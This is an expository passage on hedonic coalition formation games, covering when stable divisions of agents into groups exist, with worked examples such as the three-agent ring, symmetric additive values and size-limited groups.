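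Predicting where the agents' own moves will lead is also hard in general. Brandt and colleagues proved that, given a starting division, it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of moves by consent leads to an individually stable division. It is co-NP-hard to decide whether every sequence does, which roughly means that it is NP-hard to decide whether the agents can fail to settle. Both results hold even if agents are never indifferent. Researchers often prove such results by building a larger game around a small one that has no stable division or can cycle, as Darmann did with six agents who like company.

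These results concern the worst case, and it is less clear how often it arises in real groups. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) points out that many of the known hedonic games without stable divisions seem unrealistic and delicately designed, and that researchers found some of them only by computer search. The 15-agent game partly fits this description, since removing one of agents 5 to 15 and adjusting the sizes restores stability. But its cycle is driven by an agent that would rather be alone than in a group one member short, and that preference is probably common.

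Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2026) study agents who care about who is in their group, when groups must stay within size limits.

### Preferring a mix instead of a size

Agents can also have a favourite group composition that lies between the extremes. *Hedonic Diversity Games* (Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi, 2019) describes a conference dinner where junior and senior researchers choose tables. Some juniors want to relax among other juniors, while others want to meet senior people. Each agent cares only about the share of juniors at its table, and preferences over that share can be single-peaked, like preferences over size.

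A Nash stable division may again not exist. If one junior wants to avoid seniors and the only senior wants to sit with a junior, the junior keeps leaving and the senior keeps following. Bredereck and colleagues adapted Bogomolnaia and Jackson's construction to show that single-peaked preferences guarantee an individually stable division here too. Niclas Boehmer and Edith Elkind later proved that one exists even without single-peakedness. No such guarantee holds for preferences over sizes, as the 15-agent game shows.

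Convergence works the other way round. With sizes, natural single-peakedness alone ensures that moves by consent end. With shares, Brandt and colleagues needed four conditions together:

- The agents' preferences are naturally single-peaked.
- The agents are never indifferent between two different shares.
- All the agents start alone.
- An agent that wants to be only with its own type goes off alone instead of joining an existing group of that type.

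If any one of these conditions fails, the moves can cycle. The last condition makes no agent worse off, because a junior alone at a table has the same share of juniors as one at a table full of them. It is still needed, because groups of a single type can be used to build a cycle. The 2021 version stated that the other three conditions were enough, and Boehmer and Elkind's simulations also suggested that agents would settle. In Brandt and colleagues' counterexample, all agents start alone and form four groups through a long series of moves. Two juniors and two seniors then move among these groups in an endless cycle.

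## Groups that break away together: empty cores and the conditions that prevent them

Single-peaked preferences guarantee stability only against agents who move one at a time. If agents can also agree to leave together, stability can be impossible with only three agents. Suppose they rank their possible groups as follows.

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with 2 | with 3 | all three | alone |
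| 2 | with 3 | with 1 | all three | alone |
| 3 | with 1 | with 2 | all three | alone |

In each of the five possible divisions, some pair would rather be together.

| Division | Who would break away |
|---|---|
| All three alone | any pair |
| 1 with 2, 3 alone | 2 and 3 |
| 2 with 3, 1 alone | 3 and 1 |
| 1 with 3, 2 alone | 1 and 2 |
| All three together | any pair |

The core is therefore empty. The pairs form a cycle, each replaced by the next, because the agent left alone is always the favourite partner of one of the other two. But if agents can only move alone, the group of three is Nash stable, because anyone who left it would have no company.

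Whether a stable division exists can depend on whether everyone who leaves has to gain. Suppose three agents all want to be in a pair and don't care with whom. If agents 1 and 2 are together, agent 3 would like to pair up with agent 1, but agent 1 would gain nothing. All three divisions with a pair are therefore core stable, although a small favour from the agent left out would be enough to break up the pair. The strict core is empty, because under that definition a group can break away if at least one member gains and none loses.

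### Six agents who care only about size

In the ring, agents care who their partner is. Under anonymous preferences, they care only about the size of their coalition. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, showed that the core can also be empty under anonymous preferences, even with strong additional restrictions. They found the same for additively separable preferences, where an agent gives every other agent a value and ranks coalitions by the total value of their other members.

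Single-peakedness doesn't prevent an empty core either. Six agents are enough for an example.

| Agents | Group sizes, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 5, 6, 2, 1 |
| 5 and 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 1 |

With anonymous preferences, a group of size s can break away whenever at least s agents prefer size s to the size of their current group. In this game, some group can break away from every possible division of the agents.

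| Sizes of the groups | Who would break away |
|---|---|
| 6 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| 5 and 1 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| 4 and 2, with 1, 2 and 3 all in the four | 1, 2, 3 and the pair, as a group of five |
| 4 and 2, otherwise | the pair, with 5 or 6 from the group of four |
| 3 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | the pair and the single agent |
| 2, 2 and 2 | any three agents |
| Any division with two or more agents alone | two of those agents |

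In Bogomolnaia and Jackson's construction, agents 1 to 4 form one group and agents 5 and 6 form another. This is individually stable, because agent 4 would refuse a fifth member. But agents 1, 2 and 3 can leave agent 4 and form a group of five with agents 5 and 6. Agents 4, 5 and 6 then prefer to be a group of three. That leaves agents 1, 2 and 3 together, and they take agent 4 back.

### Top coalitions and a common ranking

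Banerjee and colleagues also found conditions that guarantee a core stable division. One is the top-coalition property, which a game has if every nonempty set of agents has a top coalition. A top coalition of a set X is a group within X that each member likes at least as much as any other group within X that includes that member.

One can then build a stable division greedily by forming a top coalition of all the agents, removing its members, forming a top coalition of those who remain, and so on. No group T will break away from this division. When the first group containing a member of T formed, all of T was still available, so that member likes its group at least as much as T and has no reason to leave.

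In the ring, the full set of agents has no top coalition, because every pair has a member who prefers the other partner. The game with three agents who all want a pair has the top-coalition property but no strict core stable division, so the property doesn't guarantee one. It doesn't guarantee Nash stability either. In the game of flight and pursuit, the agent who wants to be alone is a top coalition by itself, but the other agent still follows it.

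A weaker version of the property also prevents an empty core. The members of a weak top coalition can be ordered so that those who come first like the coalition best, and each later member could gain only by leaving with someone who comes earlier. The earliest member of any breakaway group would therefore need someone even earlier, who isn't in that group.

The top-coalition property holds whenever all agents rank groups the same way. Suppose teams compete for prizes and split them equally, so everyone ranks teams by prize per member. The highest-ranked team within any set of agents is then a top coalition. The ring is impossible here because it would require the team of 1 and 2 to pay more than the team of 1 and 3, the team of 1 and 3 to pay more than the team of 2 and 3, and the team of 2 and 3 to pay more than the team of 1 and 2.

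A common ranking also guarantees that breakaways eventually end, as Brandt and colleagues point out. The proof uses a list of the prize per member that each agent gets, sorted from highest to lowest. When a group S breaks away, all its members rise to S's prize. The agents they leave behind may lose, but they were already getting less than S's prize, because their former companions gained by joining S. Agents who were already getting at least S's prize are unaffected. The first entry in the list that changes therefore goes up, so no division can recur. The same argument covers agents who move alone with the consent of the group they join. If no two groups tie in the ranking, the final division is also Pareto optimal.

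### Judging a group by its best or worst part

Alcalde and Revilla proposed a condition called top responsiveness, with research teams in mind. A researcher may judge a large team by the best smaller team they could pick from it, and regard the other members as a minor nuisance.

Aziz and Brandl state the condition in terms of ch(i, X), the group that agent i likes best among those it could form within X. Three things must hold for every agent i:

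- ch(i, X) is unique for every set X that includes i.
- If i prefers ch(i, X) to ch(i, Y), it also prefers X to Y.
- If ch(i, X) and ch(i, Y) are the same and X is a proper subset of Y, then i prefers X.

The ring violates this condition. The group of three contains agent 1's favourite partner, so the condition requires agent 1 to prefer that group to being with only agent 3. If all three agents ranked the group of three second, their preferences would satisfy top responsiveness.

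The Top Covering Algorithm finds a stable division for such agents. It draws an arrow from each remaining agent to everyone in that agent's favourite group of remaining agents. For each agent, it collects everybody the agent can reach by following arrows. The smallest of these collections becomes a group, and the algorithm repeats with the agents who are left. With the group of three in second place, agent 1 points to 2, agent 2 to 3 and agent 3 to 1, so all three end up together.

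To see why this works, call the first group S. Every member of S can reach all the others, since a member that couldn't would have a smaller collection of its own. Suppose a group T that includes a member of S could break away with nobody in T losing. That member's favourite group is inside S, and T must contain all of it or the member would lose. The same is true of everybody in that favourite group, and following the arrows shows that T contains all of S. If T had any additional members, the members of S would prefer S, so T can only be S. Once S has formed, the same argument applies to the agents who remain. The resulting division is therefore in the strict core, as Dimitrov and Sung proved.

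Aziz and Brandl add mutuality, which means that agent j is in i's favourite group within a set exactly when i is in j's. Suppose each agent wants as many friends as possible in its group and, when the number of friends is equal, as few other agents as possible. If friendship is mutual, the algorithm puts each set of agents linked by chains of friendship into its own group. No agent gains by moving alone, because all its friends are already in its group, so the division is also Nash stable.

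Aziz and Brandl proved that under top responsiveness and mutuality, the division is even a strong Nash equilibrium, and no joint move can help one mover without harming another. A division can be in the strict core and Nash stable but still leave two agents wanting to swap places. In their example of such a division, agents 1 and 2 are together, as are 3 and 4, but agent 2 would rather be with 3 and agent 4 with 1, so both would gain by swapping.

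Under bottom responsiveness, agents judge a group by its worst part. If two groups have the same worst part, they like the larger one at least as much. For example, some agents want above all to avoid enemies and, if the enemies are the same, want as many friends as possible. Aziz and Brandl proved that bottom responsiveness guarantees a division in which no set of agents can move so that all of them gain and nobody in their new groups loses. Such a division is both core stable and individually stable.

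### Taking the largest acceptable group

If a single enemy outweighs any number of friends, every agent would rather be alone than in a group with an enemy. So a group is acceptable to all its members exactly when they are all friends with each other, and each agent prefers the largest such group.

*Size Monotonicity and Stability of the Core in Hedonic Games* (Dimitrov and Sung, 2011) generalises this case. A group is acceptable if every member likes it at least as much as being alone. A game is size monotonic if every agent likes a larger acceptable group at least as much as a smaller one, and is indifferent between acceptable groups of the same size. It is strongly size monotonic if agents strictly prefer the larger group.

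A core stable division always exists in such games. Repeatedly forming a largest acceptable group from the remaining players produces one. Any group that wanted to break away would have to be acceptable. When the first of its members was placed in a group, the whole breakaway group was still available, so the group chosen was at least as large. That member therefore wouldn't gain by leaving.

This condition covers games that the top-coalition property doesn't. Dimitrov and Sung describe five agents around a circle, where the only groups acceptable to all their members are single agents and pairs of neighbours. Agents 1 and 2 would most like to be in larger groups that agent 3 or another agent would refuse to join. The top-coalition property takes these preferences into account, while size monotonicity ignores them. Forming two pairs and leaving one agent alone is core stable, but the strict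 core is empty because the agent left alone could always pair with a neighbour who is indifferent to the change.

In Darmann's example, six agents prefer large groups, but the core is empty because they also care which task they do. An agent may prefer doing one task in a pair to doing another in a group of three, so size monotonicity fails.

Under strong size monotonicity, the construction can produce every core stable division if ties are broken suitably. The core is also externally stable, which means that for any division outside it, some group that belongs to a core stable division would break away. Agents can therefore reach the core from any starting point in at most n breakaways. They first form a largest acceptable group, unless one is already in place, then a largest acceptable group among the remaining agents, and so on.

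Finding a largest acceptable group may be hard, however. Every core stable division includes one, and when friendship and enmity are mutual, it is a largest set of agents who are all friends with each other. Finding such a set is the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

### Limiting who can meet

Another way to guarantee a core stable division is to restrict which groups can form. Igarashi and Elkind (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication*, study networks of agents in which a group can form only if links within it connect all its members. In their example, the left and the right in a parliament can't form a coalition without the centre. If the network has no closed loops, a theorem of Demange implies that a core stable division exists whatever the agents' preferences are.

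In the ring, suppose agents 1 and 3 can't pair up without agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 can then stay together, because agent 2 has its favourite partner and agent 3 can no longer leave for agent 1.

The general argument takes any agent as the root of the network. Each agent, starting with those at the far ends and working inwards, notes the best group it could lead from among itself and the agents beyond it, as seen from the root. It counts only groups that every other member likes at least as much as the one they noted for themselves. The root then gets the group it noted. In each part of the network that remains, the agent nearest the root gets the group it noted, and this repeats until every agent has a group. Everyone ends up with a group they like at least as much as the one they noted.

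Now suppose every member of some group could gain by breaking away together. One member is nearest the root, and all the others lie beyond it. That member could have noted this group, since the others would have accepted it. The member must have noted a group it liked at least as much, so it can't gain by breaking away.

Igarashi and Elkind found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing individually stable divisions in networks without loops. Finding a core stable division is NP-hard even when every link connects to a single central agent.

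### A condition that is both sufficient and necessary

Each of these conditions guarantees a core stable division, but games that violate them may still have one. *The core-partition of a hedonic game* (Iehlé, 2007) gives a condition that holds exactly when a core stable division exists. This condition extends Bogomolnaia and Jackson's earlier condition, ordinal balancedness.

A family of groups is balanced if one can give each group a positive weight so that, for every agent, the weights of the groups it belongs to add up to 1. The three pairs in the ring form a balanced family with weights of ½, as if each agent spent half its time with each partner. A game is ordinally balanced if, for every balanced family, there is a division that gives each agent a group at least as good as its worst group in the family. The ring is not ordinally balanced, because each agent's worst pair is its second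 choice and every division gives some agent a group it likes less.

A game can have a core stable division without being ordinally balanced. The game with five agents around a circle has one, yet it also fails the test, because each agent has a partner in the family of five pairs but every division leaves someone without an acceptable partner.

Iehlé's condition, pivotal balancedness, relies on choosing one or more key members of every possible group in advance. As Cesco (2013) restates it in *Subordinated Hedonic Games*, a family of groups is balanced in this new sense if, for every agent, the weights of the groups in which that agent is a key member add up to 1. The game is pivotally balanced if, for some choice of key members, every such family allows a division of the agents in which each agent's group is at least as good for it as some group in the family that it belongs to.

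To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a game has a core stable division. Every group has at least one member who wouldn't gain by leaving this division to join it, since otherwise the group would break away. Let these members be the key members. In any family that is balanced in the new sense, every agent is a key member of some group and likes its place in the core stable division at least as much as that group. The core stable division therefore passes the test for every such family.

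The converse follows from a lemma that Herbert Scarf published in 1967. For any choice of key members, the lemma gives a balanced family of groups such that every possible breakaway group has a member who likes each of the family's groups that include them at least as much as the breakaway. Pivotal balancedness then provides a division in which this member does at least as well as in one of those groups, so they have no reason to join the breakaway.

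The condition describes what a core stable division requires, but it is not easy to check, because one has to find suitable key members for every group and then check every balanced family. Ballester proved that deciding whether the core is empty is NP-complete, so no necessary and sufficient condition can be quick to check in general unless P = NP.

Cesco found that the search for a core stable division is simpler when every group has representatives who would like to be among themselves at least as much as in the whole group. One can then consider only groups made up of such representatives. If a division into these groups is core stable when no other groups can form, it is also core stable in the full game, because if a larger group wanted to break away, its representatives would also gain by leaving without the others.

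### Reaching the core

Even when a core stable division exists, breakaways may not lead to it. The ring becomes an example of this if its three agents change where they rank the group of three but keep the same preferences between partners.

| Rank of the group of three for agents 1, 2 and 3 | Is the group of three core stable? | Can agents reach it from a pair? | Condition that guarantees a core stable division |
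|---|---|---|---|
| first, first, first | yes | yes, but they can also cycle forever | top coalitions |
| first, third, second | yes | no | weak top coalitions |
| second, second, second | yes | no | top responsiveness |
| third, third, third | no | – | none |

If all three agents like the group of three best, they would all gain by forming it whenever only two of them are together. But a new pair can also break away each time, so the agents may keep cycling through the pairs instead. If the order of breakaways is random, they eventually form the group of three.

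Dimitrov and Sung use the games in the next two rows to show that the core need not be externally stable. In every pair, at least one agent prefers the pair to the group of three. The only group whose members all want to break away is the next pair in the ring. Agents who start in a pair therefore never reach the group of three, although they would stay in it if they started there.

Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme (2020), in *Non-convergence to stability in coalition formation games*, describe such behaviour with absorbing sets, each a smallest set of divisions that the agents never leave once they are in it. In both these games, the group of three is one absorbing set, and the three divisions with a pair together form another. Agents can fail to reach stability when a game has both an absorbing set with one division and an absorbing set with several. They also proved that divisions can follow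 each other in a cycle if and only if the preferences contain a ring.

### No satisfactory solution for every game

Since the core can be empty, one might look for a weaker notion of stability that some division always satisfies. *On coalition formation* (2003) proposed durability, which it defines by induction on the number of agents. But Barberà and Gerber (2007), in *A Note on the Impossibility of a Satisfactory Concept of Stability*, proved that no solution for coalition formation games can satisfy a set of axioms they consider reasonable. They conclude that one can't interpret a solution as a prediction of which division the agents will settle on, which is how people usually interpret stable divisions.

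The ring illustrates the difficulty, because whichever division a rule selects, some pair wants to leave it. A rule that treats the three agents alike can't select just one of the divisions with a pair, because they differ only in the agents' names. If it selects all three of these divisions, the agents can move from one to the next forever. If it selects the group of three, one has to explain why no pair leaves. Perhaps the agents foresee that a pair wouldn't last, but then the prediction depends on how far ahead they look.

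The theorem is about solutions that have to work for every game, so it doesn't undermine the guarantees for restricted preferences. With top coalitions or a common ranking, for instance, there is always a division that no group wants to leave.

### Ignoring large groups and small gains

A large group may find it hard to agree on leaving, and a small gain may not be worth the trouble. In 2021, Fanelli and colleagues proposed two ways to relax the core to reflect this. A division is q-size core stable if no group of at most q agents would break away. It is k-improvement core stable if no group could break away and multiply every member's utility by more than k.

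Limiting groups to two agents doesn't help in the ring, because in every division some pair would rather break away. Ignoring small gains may help. Suppose each agent gets 11 with its favourite partner, 10 with the other, 5 in the group of three and 0 alone. If agents 1 and 2 are together, agents 2 and 3 would rather form a pair, but agent 2 would gain only 10 per cent. The division is therefore 1.1-improvement core stable.

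*Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (Demeulemeester and Peters, 2024) studies how the two relaxations are related. It covers games in which any two agents value each other equally, and an agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns its companions, multiplied by a factor that depends only on group size. A 2-size core stable division always exists. Such a division results from repeatedly pairing the two remaining agents who value each other most, until only negative values are left. No other pair wants to break away, because at least one of its members already has a partner it values at least as much or would rather be alone.

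A larger group can gain by breaking away even when no pair can. Suppose ten people are all friends with each other, but each is currently paired with a different friend from outside the ten. In a fractional hedonic game, a person's utility is the total value they place on the others in their group, divided by the size of the group. If every friend is worth 1, each of the ten currently gets ½. No two of them would gain by pairing up, since each would again get ½, but all ten together would get 9/10 each, which is 1.8 times as much.

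Demeulemeester and Peters proved that this is the worst case for groups of ten. In a fractional game, if no group of up to q agents wants to break away, a larger group of m agents can't multiply every member's utility by more than

1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋/m,

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. This is never more than q/(q − 1), so a q-size core stable division is also q/(q − 1)-improvement core stable, as Fanelli and colleagues had conjectured. If no group of up to three agents wants to leave, for instance, no group can raise everybody's utility by more than half.

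A larger group doesn't always have a higher limit. For q = 3, the limit is 1.25 for groups of four, 1.2 for groups of five and 1.33 for groups of six. Demeulemeester and Peters found this pattern using a computer program that searched for games with the largest possible gains.

In fractional games, every q-size core stable division also has at least (q − 1)/(2q) of the highest possible global utility. This bound is a quarter if only pairs can break away (q = 2) and a third if groups of three can too (q = 3), and it approaches half as q grows.

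Without the division by group size, preferences are additively separable and the possible gain has no fixed limit. The value for each of the ten friends would rise from 1 to 9, and with more friends it would rise by a larger factor.

In both kinds of game, these limits hold only if agents value each other equally. Suppose agent 1 values only agent 2, agent 2 values only agent 3, and agent 3 values only agent 1, and each has a utility of 1 in their current group, apart from the other two. No two of them would leave together, because one of the two would get nothing from the other. But all three would gain by leaving together if they valued their favourites highly enough, and there is no limit to that gain.

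## Agents who value each other equally, and limits on group size

When agents care who is in their group, one simple condition guarantees a Nash stable division: any two agents value each other equally. The condition applies to additively separable preferences, where each agent i puts a value vᵢ(j) on every other agent j and adds up the values of its companions. In a group S, agent i gets

uᵢ(S) = Σ vᵢ(j), summed over all j in S other than i.

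An agent on its own gets 0, and a negative vᵢ(j) means that agent i would rather be without agent j. With 15 agents, each states 14 values instead of ranking 16,384 groups. The preferences are symmetric if vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i) for every pair. There is no list of tasks, so agents can join any group or stay alone.

### Why symmetry is enough

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that symmetric agents always have a Nash stable division. They add up the values of all pairs who share a group. When an agent changes groups, only the pairs that include that agent change. The sum loses the agent's values for its old companions and gains its values for its new ones, so it changes by exactly what the agent gains. This makes the sum a potential function, like Rosenthal's for agents with identical payoffs, so moves that benefit the mover must eventually end.

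Global utility includes each pair's value twice, once for each member, so an agent's move raises it by twice that agent's gain. A division with the highest global utility is therefore Nash stable.

Suppose four agents value each other as follows.

| | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Agent 2 | | 4 | −2 |
| Agent 3 | | | 3 |

If they all start alone, they can settle in four moves.

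| Move | New division | Mover's utility | Sum of pair values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 joins 2 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 |
| 2 leaves 1 for 3 | {1}, {2, 3}, {4} | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| 4 joins 2 and 3 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} | 0 → 1 | 4 → 5 |
| 2 goes back to 1 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 2 → 3 | 5 → 6 |

A move can still harm another agent, as in the third move, where agent 4 joins although agent 2 dislikes it. But the other agents' gains and losses always add up to the mover's own gain. In the second move, agent 3 gains four points and agent 1 loses three, for a total of one point, which equals agent 2's gain from moving.

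Agents who move one at a time don't always find the best division. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value each other at 2, as do 3 and 4. Agents 1 and 3 value each other at 3, as do 2 and 4, and the remaining two pairs value each other at −2. The division {1, 2}, {3, 4} is Nash stable, because an agent who joined the other pair would get 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2. But every agent would get 3 in the division {1, 3}, {2, 4}.

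The same proof works when values belong to sets of agents of any size, not just pairs. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2015) defines subset-neutral games, in which every set of agents has a single value and an agent's utility is the sum of the values of all the sets within its group that include it. Suksompong's example is a police department where the chief forms teams within each subdivision, and officers care about all the teams they will serve on. When an officer moves to another subdivision, only the sets that include that officer change, so the sum of the values of all sets within groups again rises by exactly the officer's gain.

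These games can describe preferences that additive ones can't. Suppose there are three agents, each pair is worth 1, and the set of all three is worth −10. Each agent gets 1 in a pair but 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 in the group of three. Agent 1 is therefore better off when agent 3 joins if agent 1 was alone, but worse off if agent 1 was already with agent 2. The partition into one pair and one agent alone is Nash stable.

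A Nash stable partition is not guaranteed even when all members of a group value it equally, as under a common ranking. In one of Suksompong's examples, agents 1 and 2 would each leave any group that includes agent 3, but agent 3 always prefers company to being alone, so no partition is Nash stable.

### Finding the stable division

If the values are small whole numbers, the agents quickly reach a stable division through their own moves. For example, 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. If no value exceeds 10, the sum of the values of pairs in the same group can't exceed 49,500. This sum is 0 when all agents start alone, and each move raises it by at least 1, so they settle within 49,500 moves.

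When the values have many digits, each move may raise the sum by only a tiny fraction of its range, so the number of moves can be very large. Gairing and Savani showed in *Computing Stable Outcomes in Symmetric Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that finding a Nash stable division, or even an individually stable one, is PLS-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of finding a solution that no single small change can improve. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PLS-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would yield algorithms for all problems of this kind.

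### Symmetry and groups that leave together

The final division of the four agents is not core stable, because agents 2 and 3 each get 3 but would get 4 if they left together. Neither can gain by moving alone, because agent 2 would have to put up with agent 4, and agent 3 with agent 1. If they pair up, the division becomes {1}, {2, 3}, {4}, which is core stable because no group wants to break away. Agent 4 would like to join the pair, but agent 2 would refuse, so the division is also individually stable.

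Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez showed that other symmetric games have an empty core. Six agents, labelled A, B, C, x, y and z, are enough to construct one.

| Pairs | Value |
|---|---|
| A and x, B and y, C and z | 4 |
| x and B, y and C, z and A | 3 |
| A and B, B and C, C and A | 2 |
| All other pairs | −10 |

Every pair worth −10 includes x, y or z. That agent can get at most 7 from the rest of the group, so it would rather be alone. The best groups without such a pair are these three.

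| Group | Utilities |
|---|---|
| A, x, B | A gets 6, x gets 7, B gets 5 |
| B, y, C | B gets 6, y gets 7, C gets 5 |
| C, z, A | C gets 6, z gets 7, A gets 5 |

Any two of these groups have a member in common, so only one can form at a time. If A, x and B are together, B would rather be with y and C. C agrees because it can get at most 4 from the agents left over, and y agrees because it can get at most 3. Then C leaves with z and A, and A returns to x and B. If none of the three groups has formed, nobody gets more than 4, and any of the three groups would break away.

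Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) proved in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* that deciding whether the core is empty is NP-hard, even with symmetric preferences.

### When liking is one-sided

Without symmetry, even a game with two agents can lack a Nash stable division. If agent 1 values agent 2 at −1 and agent 2 values agent 1 at 1, the game is again flight and pursuit, which has an individually stable division but no Nash stable one.

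Individual stability can fail too, even if agents always like those who like them. Suppose five agents sit around a circle, and each values its right-hand neighbour at 2, its left-hand neighbour at 1 and the other two at −4. In any group of three or more, some agent is with a non-neighbour, gets at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 and would rather be alone. That leaves only partitions into pairs of neighbours and single agents, and since five is odd, at least one agent is alone. The agent to the left of a lone agent would rather join it than stay alone or with its present partner. The lone agent would accept, because it values its left-hand neighbour at 1, so no partition is individually stable.

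In this example, the five agents' likes and dislikes are all mutual, and only the strength of the liking differs. Symmetry rules out the example for the same reason a common ranking rules out the ring of three agents. Each pair around the circle would have to be worth more than the pair before it, which is impossible because the circle returns to the first pair.

Suksompong reports that Bogomolnaia and Jackson found games that have no individually stable division even though likes are mutual and preferences have a form of single-peakedness. Deciding whether an individually stable division exists is NP-complete. One always exists, however, if agents assign one value to every friend and another to every enemy.

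### How often stability fails

In *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Kraiczy asked whether games without a stable division are typical or exceptional. They drew each agent's value for every other agent independently from the same distribution and let the number of agents grow.

If the average value is positive and there are many agents, everybody almost certainly has a positive total value for the rest, so one group of all the agents is Nash stable. If values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the probability that a Nash stable division exists tends to zero as the number of agents grows, while the probability that an individually stable one exists tends to one.

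A rough calculation suggests why Nash stability fails. Suppose 100 agents form two groups of 50. An agent stays if the total value of its own group is higher than that of the other group and isn't negative. Either total is about equally likely to be the higher one, and the higher total is negative only if both are, which has a probability of 1/4. The agent therefore stays with a probability of about ½ × ¾ = 3/8, and all 100 stay with a probability of about (3/8)^100. There are fewer than 2^99 ways to form the two groups, so on average a game has fewer than one trillionth of a stable division of this kind. For k groups of equal size and n agents, the corresponding average is roughly

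(1 − 2^(−k))^n / k!

With few groups, some agent almost certainly dislikes all of them. With many groups, the factor k! makes the average small.

Vetoes change this because every member of a group must consent to a newcomer. If agents' values are random, the probability that none of a group's 20 members objects to a given newcomer is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. In groups of 20, 1,000 agents have 49,000 possible moves to another group, and on average about 0.05 of these would meet no objection.

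Bullinger and Kraiczy's algorithm must also ensure that nobody would rather be alone. It first forms small groups whose members value each other highly, then merges them and adds the agents left over. The size of the final groups is proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents. Their members would also object to losing any companion, so nobody can get their group's consent to leave.

In this model, whether Alice likes Bob is independent of whether Bob likes Alice. Real friendships are probably more mutual, and so closer to the symmetric case. The result for Nash stability may therefore be too pessimistic for groups of friends.

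### Group size as a rule

So far, agents could form groups of any size. But a teacher who assigns coursework might require groups of three to five students, whatever the students prefer.

*Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski et al., 2025) studies agents with additively separable preferences when every group must have between λ and μ members. Some numbers of agents can't be divided this way. For example, eight students can't be split into groups of five to seven. When λ < μ, a division always exists if there are at least (λ − 1)μ/(μ − λ) agents, which is 14 in this example.

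Nobody can join a full group, but it is less obvious whether somebody may leave a group if that would make it too small. A teacher might forbid it, but the student who leaves may not care. Bullinger and colleagues consider both rules, as well as contractual Nash stability, where only the members of the group that somebody is leaving can object. If the minimum group size is at least two, the results are as follows.

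| Kind of stability | Symmetric values, no leaving a group at its minimum | Any values, no leaving a group at its minimum | Leaving always allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | guaranteed | can fail | can fail |
| Individual | guaranteed | can fail | can fail |
| Contractual Nash | guaranteed | can fail | can fail |
| Contractual individual | guaranteed | guaranteed | can fail |

The guarantees in the first column follow from the same potential function. If every move leads to a permitted division, the permitted division with the highest global utility is Nash stable. The last guarantee holds because, even without symmetry, a move that helps the mover and harms nobody raises global utility.

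The last entry in the table is surprising, because without size limits every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable division. Four students who have to work in groups of two or three provide a counterexample. One of them is a good programmer. The programmer and each of the other three value each other at 1, and those three are indifferent to each other. They can only be divided into two pairs. A student in the pair without the programmer gains by joining the programmer's pair, the programmer gains too, and nobody objects. But the student left behind is alone, which the size limits don't allow. The usual proof lets agents make such moves until none remain. It fails here because, as Bullinger and colleagues point out, a move can lead to a division that isn't permitted.

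The paper's general version of this example uses 2λ agents, which works only if 2λ agents are too many for one group. If groups of four were allowed, the four students could all work together and nobody could leave. The example would work again with a fifth student who also values only the programmer. The students would then have to form a group of three and a group of two, and somebody outside the programmer's group could always join it.

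If groups must have two or three members and agents can't leave a group at its minimum size, a counterexample needs at least five agents. With four agents, both groups are pairs, so nobody can move. Five agents form a group of three and a pair, and only the members of the group of three can move.

For individual stability, suppose the five agents are in a circle and each values only the next one, at 1. At least one member of the group of three has its favourite in the pair. That agent can join the pair, because nobody there minds and the group it leaves still has two members. The pair is now a group of three, so the same argument applies again.

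For contractual Nash stability, all values are 0 or −1. Agents a and b dislike each other, while c₁ dislikes c₂, c₂ dislikes c₃ and c₃ dislikes c₁. The group of three contains either both a and b or at least two of c₁, c₂ and c₃, so one of its members dislikes another. That agent moves to the pair, which contains nobody it dislikes. No one objects to its leaving, because no one values it positively.

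### A maximum without a minimum

If the only limit on groups is a maximum size, leaving a group never breaks the rules. Symmetry then guarantees that a Nash stable division exists, and a contractually individually stable division always exists. Bullinger and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a contractually individually stable division. Their algorithm also corrects an earlier one by Aziz, Brandt and Seedig for games without size limits. The earlier algorithm could return an unstable division because it ignored the friends an agent could bring along when joining a group.

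A maximum group size can destroy stability that exists without it. Suppose each of the three agents in the ring from the previous section values its favourite partner at 2 and the other agent at 1. If all three form one group, each gets 3 and none wants to leave. If groups can have at most two members, one member of any pair prefers the agent left out, so no division is even individually stable.

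When any member of a group can veto another's departure, a stable division always exists if groups have at most two members. To find one, agents take turns choosing their favourite available partner, as long as they value that partner positively. An agent who chose has no better option among those still free, and an agent who was chosen can't leave because the partner would object. With any larger maximum, a stable division may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete, as it is for Nash and individual stability with any maximum of at least two.

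Deciding whether a Nash stable division exists is NP-complete when the minimum group size is at least two and the maximum is at least four and larger than the minimum. Bullinger and colleagues list the same question as open for individual stability and contractual Nash stability.

### Small groups that break away

A maximum size also limits which groups can break away. When groups have at most two members, core stability becomes the stable roommates problem, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. With symmetric values, a stable division always exists, because one can again pair off the agents who value each other most. Without symmetry, *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution* (2026) proves that stable divisions are rare in large games where people rank each other at random.

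Levinger, Hazon and colleagues (2024), in *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size*, study larger groups, using travellers who share cars as an example. All values are symmetric and none is negative, so without a size limit everybody would travel together. In the unweighted version, each traveller wants as many friends as possible in the car. Levinger and colleagues proved that in this version a core stable division always exists if cars hold three people.

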